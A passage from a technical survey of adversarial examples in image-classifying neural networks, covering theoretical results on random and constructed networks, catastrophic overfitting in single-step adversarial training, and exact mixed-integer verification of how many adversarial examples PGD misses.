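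*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the requirement that layers shrink. For any fixed depth, a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example if the narrowest layer's width exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The proof tracks how the network transforms a ball around x, and the narrowest layers matter most because they limit the dimension of the ball's image.

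For a network with ℓ hidden layers, that condition requires a minimum width of (Cℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ), multiplied by a factor that depends on the probability of failure, where C is an unspecified constant and d_max is the largest width. Even for ℓ = 1, C = 1 and log d_max = 10, this is 10^240 units. No one could build a network nearly that wide, so the theorem describes a limit of ever larger networks.

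Depth must also be limited. Bartlett and colleagues show that when the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, so there is no nearby sign change to find.

The upper limit on width is unnecessary. Montanari and Wu let the width grow at any rate as d increases, and they require little of the activation beyond continuity and a derivative that grows no faster than a polynomial. They show that the function is nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction. The gradient at x depends on the first layer's weights in a limited way. The products w_ℓ·x determine how active each unit is, and one can fix these products and treat the parts of the weights perpendicular to x as a fresh random draw. Because the argument doesn't cover other directions, it proves that a gradient step flips the sign, but not that the step comes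 near the maximum.

Montanari and Wu also explain why the scale of the input matters. If the activation is max(0, t − 1) and the input is much shorter than √d, all units receive values far below 1 and output zero. A small change to the input leaves the output at zero, so the gradient gives no direction. The thresholding filters in Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network can produce the same kind of flat region.

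The most recent extension covers convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, in which the same small set of weights applies at every position. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that one gradient step of bounded length flips the sign with a probability of at least 95%. Their sketch of the proof, which follows the gradient continuously, needs three facts:

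1. The output is at most a in size.
2. The gradient at the input is at least C long.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's norm then stays at least 2C/3, so moving the input a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a. This perturbation is essentially as small as possible, because even a random linear classifier requires one of order ‖x‖/√d. The theorem excludes ReLU units, but Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would cover them.

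| Theorem | Random network | Activation | Condition on width | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fixed depth | ReLU | each layer much narrower than the last | many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers | smooth or ReLU | less than exponential in d; for ReLU also more than about d·log²d | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fixed depth | ReLU | narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | one step |
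| Montanari and Wu | two or more layers | almost any | grows with d at any rate | one step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | fixed depth, convolutional | smooth | limited growth from layer to layer | one step |

### A penalty that leaves one maximum

For trained weights, a guarantee has to come from the form of the problem. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed limit on the attacker with a price for distance. The attacker maximises

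ℓ(x′) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖²,

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the changed input x′, and γ sets the price. Suppose that the loss is L-smooth, meaning that its gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Along any straight line, the slope of ℓ then rises at a rate of at most L. The penalty lowers the slope at a rate of exactly γ. If γ is greater than L, the slope of the whole expression falls everywhere, at a rate of at least γ − L.

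This property is called strong concavity. If the slope along every line only falls, the function cannot go down and then up again, so it has a single maximum. Gradient ascent with a suitable step size reduces its distance to this maximum by at least a constant factor per step.

The maximiser x* of the penalised loss also solves the original problem for one particular radius. No perturbation of length ‖x* − x‖ or less gives a higher loss, because it would then also have a higher penalised loss. The search therefore finds the true inner maximum over the ℓ2 ball of that radius around x. However, the radius differs from input to input, and the attacker can adjust it only indirectly, through γ.

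The radius is also small. At x*, the gradients of the loss and the penalty balance, so ‖∇ℓ(x*)‖ = γ‖x* − x‖. Since γ is greater than L, the perturbation x* − x is shorter than ‖∇ℓ(x*)‖/L. Over a distance of ‖∇ℓ(x*)‖/L, the gradient can change by at most ‖∇ℓ(x*)‖. Allowing larger perturbations requires lowering γ, and the guarantee no longer holds once γ falls below L.

Plain ReLU networks have no finite L, because their slope jumps. For example, two ReLU units can compute |δ| = max(0, δ) + max(0, −δ), and |δ| − (γ/2)δ² has two peaks, at 1/γ and −1/γ, for every positive γ. Raising γ brings the peaks closer together but never merges them. Replacing |δ| with the smooth function √(δ² + 0.01), whose curvature is at most 10, leaves one peak for any γ above 10. That peak is at δ = 0, where the attacker changes nothing, so the condition can be restrictive.

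Sinha and colleagues trained an MNIST network with ELU units, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, using 15 steps for the inner search. At their chosen γ, the penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. Their training matched or outperformed the other methods they tried against imperceptible changes, but did worse than those methods against large ones. They acknowledge that for small γ their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

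### Reaching a local maximum

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) analyses the usual attack, which takes many steps within a fixed limit. The network is a random two-layer network with softplus units, which compute log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of the ReLU. The loss is quadratic, (y − f)², and the attacker may move the input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. The paper proves that, with high probability, PGD ends close to a local maximum after a polynomial number of steps.

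The gradient is never zero inside the ball, so each step raises the loss until the search reaches the boundary. There, the search can stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Deng and colleagues show that each such point is either a local maximum or a local minimum along the surface. So there are no saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, which could slow the search for a long time. A run from a random start inside the ball also avoids the minima.

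A local maximum may still be much lower than the global maximum, as in the one-coordinate example. Deng and colleagues find that the boundary has only one local maximum when ε is below some threshold, so the search reaches the global maximum.

The theorem requires a hidden layer with at least on the order of d^(5/2) units, which is about 17 million for the 784 pixels of MNIST. The limit ε must be below a constant divided by log²m, where m is the number of units, and the step size η must be below ε². The theorem allows on the order of 1/η² steps. If all the unstated constants were 1, ε would have to be below 0.0036 and the guarantee would allow about six billion steps. The theorem is therefore far from covering the 7 to 40 steps used in practice.

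Such a small ε also means that the search will usually not change the predicted class. The output and its gradient are of order 1, so flipping the output's sign takes an input change of order 1, whereas the permitted ε shrinks as the network gets wider. Deng and colleagues also assume that the output stays a certain distance from the label throughout the ball. Their theorem therefore concerns increasing the loss in a region where the predicted class usually stays the same.

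### Networks that hide a puzzle

Without assumptions about a network's weights, deciding whether an adversarial example exists can be intractable. Katz, Barrett and colleagues prove in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but a fast method of finding solutions would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

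A small construction shows how a network can contain such a problem. (It is an illustration, not the proof by Katz and colleagues.) The problem 3-SAT consists of yes-or-no variables and m clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks for values that satisfy every clause. Let each variable be an input coordinate between 0 for no and 1 for yes. The expression

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if the example clause holds and 0 if it fails. Add the corresponding expressions for all the clauses, and then add m·|2a − 1| for each variable a to reward values at either end. The sum is a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

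Every corner of the perturbation set is now a local maximum, and with n variables there are 2ⁿ corners. Each corner assigns true or false to every variable, and the objective there equals mn plus the number of satisfied clauses. The reward for extreme values outweighs all the clauses together, so gradient ascent moves each coordinate to the nearer end of its range, and a random start leads to a random assignment. With 100 variables and only one satisfying assignment, a run finds it with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

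Suppose the network changes its prediction only if all the clauses hold. If each clause has three different variables, random true/false values satisfy seven eighths of the clauses on average. With 100 variables, a typical run achieves 99.9% of the greatest possible rise in output from the centre of the set without changing the prediction. Coming close to the highest loss therefore does not guarantee success either.

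Shrinking the perturbation set does not remove the difficulty, because larger weights in the first layer reproduce the same landscape on a smaller scale. A smooth activation alone doesn't remove it either, because it can approximate the ReLU closely enough to keep the order of the peaks. It does make L finite, but that helps only for changes that are small relative to 1/L.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the smallest adversarial change in ℓ1 norm to within a factor of 0.99·ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. For 10,000 neurons, the factor is about 9.1. The proof translates the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element,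 into a ReLU network.

Weng and colleagues state the result for algorithms that give a lower bound on the minimum distance to an adversarial example, but it also applies to attacks. If a fast attack always found an adversarial example at a distance within a factor α of the minimum, dividing that distance by α would give a lower bound with the same guarantee.

### Random, constructed and trained weights

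The success theorems and the hardness theorems are compatible because they concern different networks. Bubeck and colleagues fix an input and show that one gradient step finds an adversarial example for most random draws of the weights. A hardness proof requires only some networks on which fast methods fail, and their weights can be chosen freely. In the 3-SAT network, the weights encode the clauses, and the gradient reverses in the middle of the perturbation set. A random draw would almost never produce such a pattern.

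The tasks also differ. The random-network theorems guarantee a sign change at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, whereas verification means determining whether one exists within an exact distance. Finding a sign change at distance 1 doesn't show whether there is another at distance 0.5.

Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence about how hard typical cases are. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLU units in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks they checked. Weng and colleagues' fast algorithms gave lower bounds within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact minimum on small networks.

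The theorems on random weights and those on hardness leave the question open for trained networks, because trained weights are neither independent random numbers nor an encoded puzzle. Bartlett and colleagues leave to future work whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 theorem on two-layer ReLU networks that classify every training example correctly by the end of training. It shows that these networks are not robust if the number of training examples is at most √d, where d is the input dimension. For inputs the size of MNIST images, this limit is 28 examples, whereas people train on tens of thousands.

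Adversarially trained networks clearly differ from the random model. An MNIST image has an average length of 9.21 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the model predicts a sign change at an ℓ2 distance of about 9.21/28, or 0.33. A rough calculation that treats the classifier as a random linear function gives about 0.015 per pixel if the attacker instead moves every pixel by the same amount, following the signs of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues' robust network withstands PGD on almost 90% of test images with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, twenty times as much. Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training can produce networks that resist a single gradient step but not several, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge.

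The search may also become harder as training proceeds. Deng and colleagues adversarially trained a convolutional network on MNIST and started PGD where the loss was locally lowest. After a few passes through the training data, PGD left these points easily, at least for inputs on a small scale. After many passes, it took significantly longer to leave them. They expect such a slowdown because the gradient of the loss has the network's remaining error as a factor, which training drives towards zero.

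## Training with a single gradient step

In a wide network with random weights, one gradient step achieves most of the increase in loss that any search could. Adversarial training then updates the weights using the points that the search returns, so the training partly determines how well the search performs. A single step can reach a loss within a few per cent of PGD's in one epoch (one pass through the training data) and fall far short of it in the next.

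### Measuring local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest error of the linear prediction on which FGSM relies:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

Here ℓ is the loss as a function of the input and ∇ℓ(x) is its gradient at x. If γ is zero, the loss is exactly linear within the perturbation set.

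A small γ guarantees that FGSM comes close to the true maximum loss. FGSM picks the allowed change with the highest linear prediction of the loss, P. By the definition of γ, the true loss at the FGSM point is at least P − γ, and no allowed change has a true loss above P + γ. FGSM therefore falls short of the true maximum by at most 2γ. If γ is large, FGSM may still come close to the maximum, but this bound no longer guarantees it.

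Qin and colleagues adversarially trained large Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, varying the number of PGD steps in the inner search. They tracked γ on the training images, then attacked each network with MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn.

| PGD steps in training | Size of γ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
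| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

If a network is trained with four or more gradient steps in the inner maximisation, a single FGSM step on the finished network would come within about 0.2 of the highest loss. The linear prediction of the cross-entropy can be wrong by about 10 when training uses only one or two steps, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in the probability of the correct label. Increasing the number of steps from 4 to 16 gains almost nothing.

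Finding γ is itself a non-concave maximisation, and Qin and colleagues used 50 PGD steps for it, so their values are lower bounds. The finding that γ is large after training with one or two steps therefore still holds, but the small values are less certain because the search could have missed a larger error.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained with FGSM can gain some robustness before they fail. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports results for a smaller network, PreAct ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with ε = 8/255. Starting FGSM from the unchanged image gave 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. When training was stopped just before the failure, accuracy under the same attack was 38.86%.

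They named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops to zero on the training images as well as the test images. The network has fitted the attack used in training and lost its resistance to others.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked gradient alignment on the test images during such a run. Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its perturbation set. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

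1. At initialisation, gradient alignment was 0.85, so a single step was already a reasonable search.
2. For more than 20 epochs, FGSM did almost as well as PGD. The average loss that PGD found was never more than 1.05 times the FGSM loss.
3. Around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The FGSM and PGD changes stopped pointing in similar directions.
4. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

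After the collapse, FGSM images were about as easy to classify as clean ones. One coordinate is enough to see how this can happen. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at the unchanged input δ = 0, rises to 3 at δ = 0.4 and then falls to 0.1 at the edge, δ = 1. The gradient at 0 points right, so FGSM jumps to the edge and finds a loss of 0.1, lower than where it began. PGD with steps of 0.1 stops at the peak. Training on the FGSM point has little left to correct there and never visits the peak. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

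In real networks, the single gradient step sometimes lowers the loss instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the resulting inputs "abnormal adversarial examples". A few appear before the collapse, and in the paper's experiments, penalising them during training prevented the collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse at ε = 10/255 even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights grew far larger than those of the other filters. Slight noise then switched many of its ReLU units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

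### Random starts

Wong and colleagues improved single-step training by starting FGSM at a random point in the perturbation set. With the usual step of 8/255, accuracy under PGD attack rose from 0.00% to 44.01%, and a step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. Training with seven PGD steps reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM. They also trained two small MNIST networks, one with each method, and verified with an exact solver that the two were almost equally robust at ε = 0.1 (96.8% for FGSM, 96.7% for PGD).

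The remedy is sensitive to the step size, and with a step of 16/255 accuracy fell back to 0.00%. Wong and colleagues suspected that training collapses because plain FGSM's perturbations lack variety. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε or not at all, so the network is never trained on the values in between. To support this, they showed that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tend to lie further inside the perturbation set than those against a robust one.

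Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD in training and then pushing every pixel change to −ε or ε. The network trained without intermediate values had 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training therefore does not need varied perturbations within the set if the search chooses the corner well.

They explain the benefit by the length of the change. If the start is uniformly random and the step size is α, the average squared ℓ2 length of the final change is

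d·(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3),

where d is the number of input coordinates. For α = 1.25ε, the typical length is about 89% of FGSM's √d·ε. For α = 2ε every pixel ends at an edge of its range, so the length is the same as FGSM's. With ε = 8/255, these are the steps of 10/255 and 16/255 with which Wong and colleagues succeeded and failed.

The linear prediction is more accurate for shorter changes, so shortening the plain FGSM step should work without any randomness, and it did. With early stopping, a fixed step of 7/255 gave 45.35% and the random start 45.60%, compared with 36.35% for the full step. The drawback is that training on shorter changes covers less of the perturbation set.

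On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest ε at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to only 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under attack was 0%. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but the version with a random start collapsed at 6/255, to 0.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so this difference may be chance, but the length of the perturbation doesn't explain it.

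### Penalties for curvature

If the trouble is that gradients change direction within the perturbation set, one can penalise the change itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds to the training loss a multiple of one minus the gradient alignment. It compares only directions, so the network cannot reduce the penalty merely by shrinking its gradients. Their CIFAR-10 results without early stopping, averaged over five runs, give the accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

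| Search used in training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse when its weight was large enough, even at ε = 32/255, although accuracy on clean images was only 23% at that ε. When the weight was too small, some or all of the runs collapsed. The penalty also requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training take about three times as long as plain FGSM and loses much of the time saved by using a single step.

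FGSM with GradAlign is also less robust than PGD training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it reached 24.04% robust accuracy at ε = 12/255, compared with 38.32% for ten-step PGD training. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, lowered its CIFAR-10 robust accuracy at ε = 16/255 from 28.88% to 20.56%, so the PGD evaluation had overestimated its robustness.

Qin and colleagues penalise γ directly. Each update first searches for the point where the linear prediction is most wrong, then reduces the error there. With two search steps, this method reached 44.50% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. With one search step it reached only 1.60%, so this search can also be too weak.

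On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the method trained in 7 hours with 2 steps, while adversarial training took 36 hours with 30 steps. The method's accuracy under attack was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. This version of the method also penalises the size of the predicted change in loss. At ε = 16/255, the advantage disappeared. The method used ten steps and reached 6.1% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training reached 6.3% and was much more accurate on clean images.

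### The effect of a larger ε

A larger perturbation set also makes the outer problem harder, even with a multi-step search. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, study the worst-case loss as a function of the weights. Their example has one input x = 1, one weight θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The attacker may move x between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 as θ increases through zero. At ε = 0.6 the slope goes from 0.2 to 0.8. At ε = 1.2 it goes from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss now has its minimum at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input.

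Liu and colleagues prove both effects more generally. In a linear classifier with several classes, zero weights are optimal when ε is large enough. In a smooth non-linear network, the weight gradients at two nearby settings of the weights can differ by up to a constant times the distance between the settings, plus 2εL, where L bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. The 2εL term does not shrink as the settings get closer, so the gradients can stay large and keep gradient descent on the weights from settling down.

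Their measurements on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 are consistent with this. During the first 2,000 batches (the small groups of images between weight updates), a larger ε led to smaller gradients and slower progress away from the initial weights. During the last 2,000, it led to larger gradients, and the final minima were sharper. When they moved the weights slightly in the direction of greatest curvature, PGD returned quite different changes for the same images, whereas moving the weights in a random direction hardly affected these changes. Because they used PGD to find the worst-case inputs, some of the differences may come from the search rather than from a shift in the true maximum.

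Raising ε gradually from zero helps with slow and unstable training. For the ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, a linear increase reduced the error rate under Auto-PGD from 57.26% to 55.69%. Slow and unstable training is a different problem from catastrophic overfitting, though both get worse as ε grows.

### The feedback between training and search

Adversarial training appears to reinforce the quality of its own search. If the search finds points with nearly the highest loss, the update lowers the loss there and flattens the loss surface, which makes the next search easier. If the search misses the high points, they remain, and nothing stops the surface from bending in ways that make the next search worse. This results in gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain.

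Experiments support parts of this loop. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, changing the number of inner steps changed γ by a factor of about 100. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw gradient alignment and robustness disappear in the same epoch, but this timing alone does not show which caused the other. GradAlign provides better evidence, because keeping the gradients aligned kept a one-step search usable.

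The claim that training selects weights because they make the search fail is an interpretation. The usual update holds the attacker's change fixed while it adjusts the weights, so it has no term that directly rewards making the next search fail. The collapse could begin as a side effect of lowering the loss at the FGSM points and then sustain itself once those points are harmless.

The number of steps alone does not determine how good the search is. Two-step training at ε = 8/255 gave 0% in Qin and colleagues' experiments and 48.43% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that their learning-rate schedule, step size and plain sign steps explain the difference. Qin and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that scales each coordinate's step separately. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step runs averaged only 9.92%, with a standard deviation of 14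 points, because some of them collapsed.

Training with longer searches may also leave some masking. When Qin and colleagues strengthened the attack on an adversarially trained network, its accuracy fell by 5.64 points, compared with 2.18 for a network trained with their penalty. They interpreted the larger drop as a possible sign of masking. But the strongest attack was MultiTargeted, which can beat an untargeted search even on a linear classifier with several classes, so masking may not explain the whole drop.

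### Disagreement about the cause in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers offer different causes for this collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links it to gradients concentrated in a few input coordinates, but concedes that the fundamental mechanism "remains elusive". *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. This forgetting could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause, since the evidence compares networks before and after it.

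In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. They argue that FGSM's changes to the images come to contain a pattern that reveals the correct class, and that the network learns to detect it through a separate internal pathway. Their collapsed network, trained with random starts at ε = 16/255, correctly classified 76.62% of images attacked with FGSM and 0.00% of those attacked with ten-step PGD.

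To test the idea, they added a penalty that pushes each FGSM direction away from the average direction for its class. The collapse did not occur, and accuracy under ten-step PGD was 33.99%. This supports a role for class-specific patterns, but accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.76%, so much of the apparent robustness was due to PGD being a weaker test. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images also helped for a while, but the collapse returned.

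In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examines the weights and tracks catastrophic overfitting in much finer detail, using a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved at least every 100 batches. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Robustness collapsed only after this decline, within about 75 batches. Images classified with the smallest margin tended to fail first. After the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD fooled the network on most images.

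Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust throughout this window. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77% of its value. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed weights than at the average. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not bring them back.

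This conflicts with the idea that collapse is a shortcut to a lower training loss. It is also hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, in which the FGSM loss fell as the PGD loss rose about tenfold. Pan's measurements cover only a short period around the collapse, so the training loss may fall later. The two networks also differ greatly in size.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. It worked with a training method that also keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. The remedy failed with plain FGSM training. Pan attributes this failure to a persistent bias in the drift that eventually shifts the average too, but does not identify the source of the bias. Random drift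 therefore cannot fully explain the collapse under plain FGSM.

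## Small networks checked by exact search

Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example in the perturbation set or proves that none exists. It can therefore show whether attacks that agree on a network's accuracy have missed the same adversarial examples. The problem is NP-complete, but verifiers can often solve it in seconds per image for ReLU networks with a few hundred or a few thousand units. Researchers have used them to count the adversarial examples that PGD misses and to measure how far other gradient attacks fall short of the optimum.

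### One binary variable per undecided unit

A ReLU unit outputs y = max(0, z) for an input z. As the attacker moves the image around the perturbation set, z stays between bounds l and u. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and y = 0. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and y = z. In both cases the unit is linear throughout the perturbation set.

Only a unit with l < 0 < u is undecided. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each such unit a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. They then replace y = max(0, z) with five constraints:

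- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth holds because z is never below l. If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the graph of the ReLU.

The rest of the network is linear, and an ℓ∞ limit restricts each pixel to a range. The requirement that a particular wrong class score higher than the correct one is also linear. Together these form a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if there is no solution for any wrong class, the network is robust at that image.

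The one-coordinate function h(δ) = 0.5·max(0, −δ) + 2·max(0, δ − 0.5) has two undecided units. They cannot both be on, and the other three on-off patterns correspond to the linear pieces of h. Within each pattern, any local maximum is the highest value for that pattern, so comparing the three highest values gives the global maximum, however small its basin.

With 100 undecided units there are about 10³⁰ patterns, so a solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the five constraints into the triangle relaxation and gives a bound that holds for all patterns. If this bound rules out a wrong answer, the solver stops. Otherwise it splits the patterns by whether one unit is on or off, computes a new bound for each half, and discards any group of patterns that cannot contain an adversarial example.

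Tight bounds l and u make the triangles small, so the solver can discard more. Tjeng and colleagues compute a rough range for each unit and refine it with a slower linear program only if the range includes both negative and positive values. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLU units, their solver averaged 3.5 seconds per MNIST image at ε = 0.1. When they replaced each range with a symmetric one from −M to M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average rose to 77 minutes.

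For a typical image, only 121 of the 4,804 units were undecided. A network of the same shape trained with PGD had 546 undecided units. On that network, the solver took 136 seconds per image and left 3% of the test images unsettled after 20 minutes each.

### How many adversarial examples PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact search on four MNIST networks of this 4,804-unit design, each trained for a different ε. For every network, the solver determined whether each of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial example.

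| ε | Error on clean images | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of attackable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the other three and leaves out images that the network misclassifies without an attack. PGD fooled the network on 222 of 249 attackable images at ε = 0.1 and on 1,309 of 2,285 at ε = 0.4.

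The error rates under PGD include images misclassified even without an attack, so they look closer to the exact rates than the last column suggests. At ε = 0.4, PGD gives a robust accuracy of 60.78%, but the true value is 51.02%.

These networks were trained with Kolter and Wong's upper bound on the loss and without any attack, so they could not adapt to PGD. The misses therefore have a different cause from those in catastrophic overfitting.

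For one PGD-trained network with two hidden layers of 200 units, the solver also determined whether each image could be attacked. At ε = 0.1, the network's error was 4.02% on clean images and 9.03% under PGD, while its true error under attack was 9.74%. PGD therefore missed 12% of the attackable images, close to the 11% it missed for the convolutional network at the same ε.

For other networks, the solver ran out of time on some images, so the share of attackable images that PGD missed is known only as a range or a minimum. PGD missed about 34% on a larger convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, and at least 28% at ε = 0.1 on a network with one hidden layer trained with a different kind of relaxation.

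The attack in these comparisons probably used little computation. The paper's appendix describes PGD with a single random start and does not give the number of steps. Restarts helped on Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, so they would probably have reduced the misses here too.

The rise from 11% to 43% also has several possible causes. Each ε has its own network, and a search with too few steps cannot cross the wider range at ε = 0.4. The number of wrong classes left to consider may also contribute. The solver could rule out an average of 6.6 classes in advance at ε = 0.1, but only 2.7 at ε = 0.4. When more wrong classes remain, an untargeted search can more easily climb towards one it cannot reach, as in Gowal and colleagues' linear example. Nobody has tested this explanation on these networks.

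### Adversarial examples near the edge

Tjeng and colleagues also used the solver to find each attackable image's minimum distortion, which is the ℓ∞ distance to its nearest adversarial example. PGD almost always succeeded when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε.

They explain this by the basins of attraction of the adversarial examples. A single run succeeds exactly when it starts in one of these basins, and the basins tend to fill more of the perturbation set when the nearest adversarial example is close to the image.

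The one-coordinate function shows the effect. Suppose the network misclassifies the input once h reaches 0.8, so that the nearest adversarial example is at δ = 0.9. If ε is 0.9, only 22% of random starts succeed. If ε is 2 and the formula for h still holds, runs that move left also reach 0.8, and 87.5% of starts succeed.

When PGD misses adversarial examples only near the limit ε, the effect on an estimate of robustness is limited, because the error rate measured at ε may be close to the true error rate at a slightly smaller ε. But Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this pattern by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the limit. The network would look robust under PGD and still be vulnerable.

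### Distance from the best possible attack

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much farther from the original image the Carlini–Wagner attack's adversarial examples were than the nearest possible ones. The attack uses gradient descent to search for the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class. They then used the complete verifier Reluplex to check repeatedly for nearer ones, until they knew the minimum distance to within 0.001.

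Their MNIST network had 24 units in each hidden layer and fewer than 100 in total. They took ten images and aimed each at all nine wrong classes, which gave 90 tasks. Under an ℓ∞ limit, Reluplex finished 38 tasks on an ordinarily trained network and 81 on an adversarially trained one. On both networks, the nearest adversarial example was on average 11.6% closer than the one the attack had found. Under an ℓ1 limit, the average gap on the adversarially trained network was 6.3%. (The paper's conclusion gives a slightly different range of 6.6% to 13%.)

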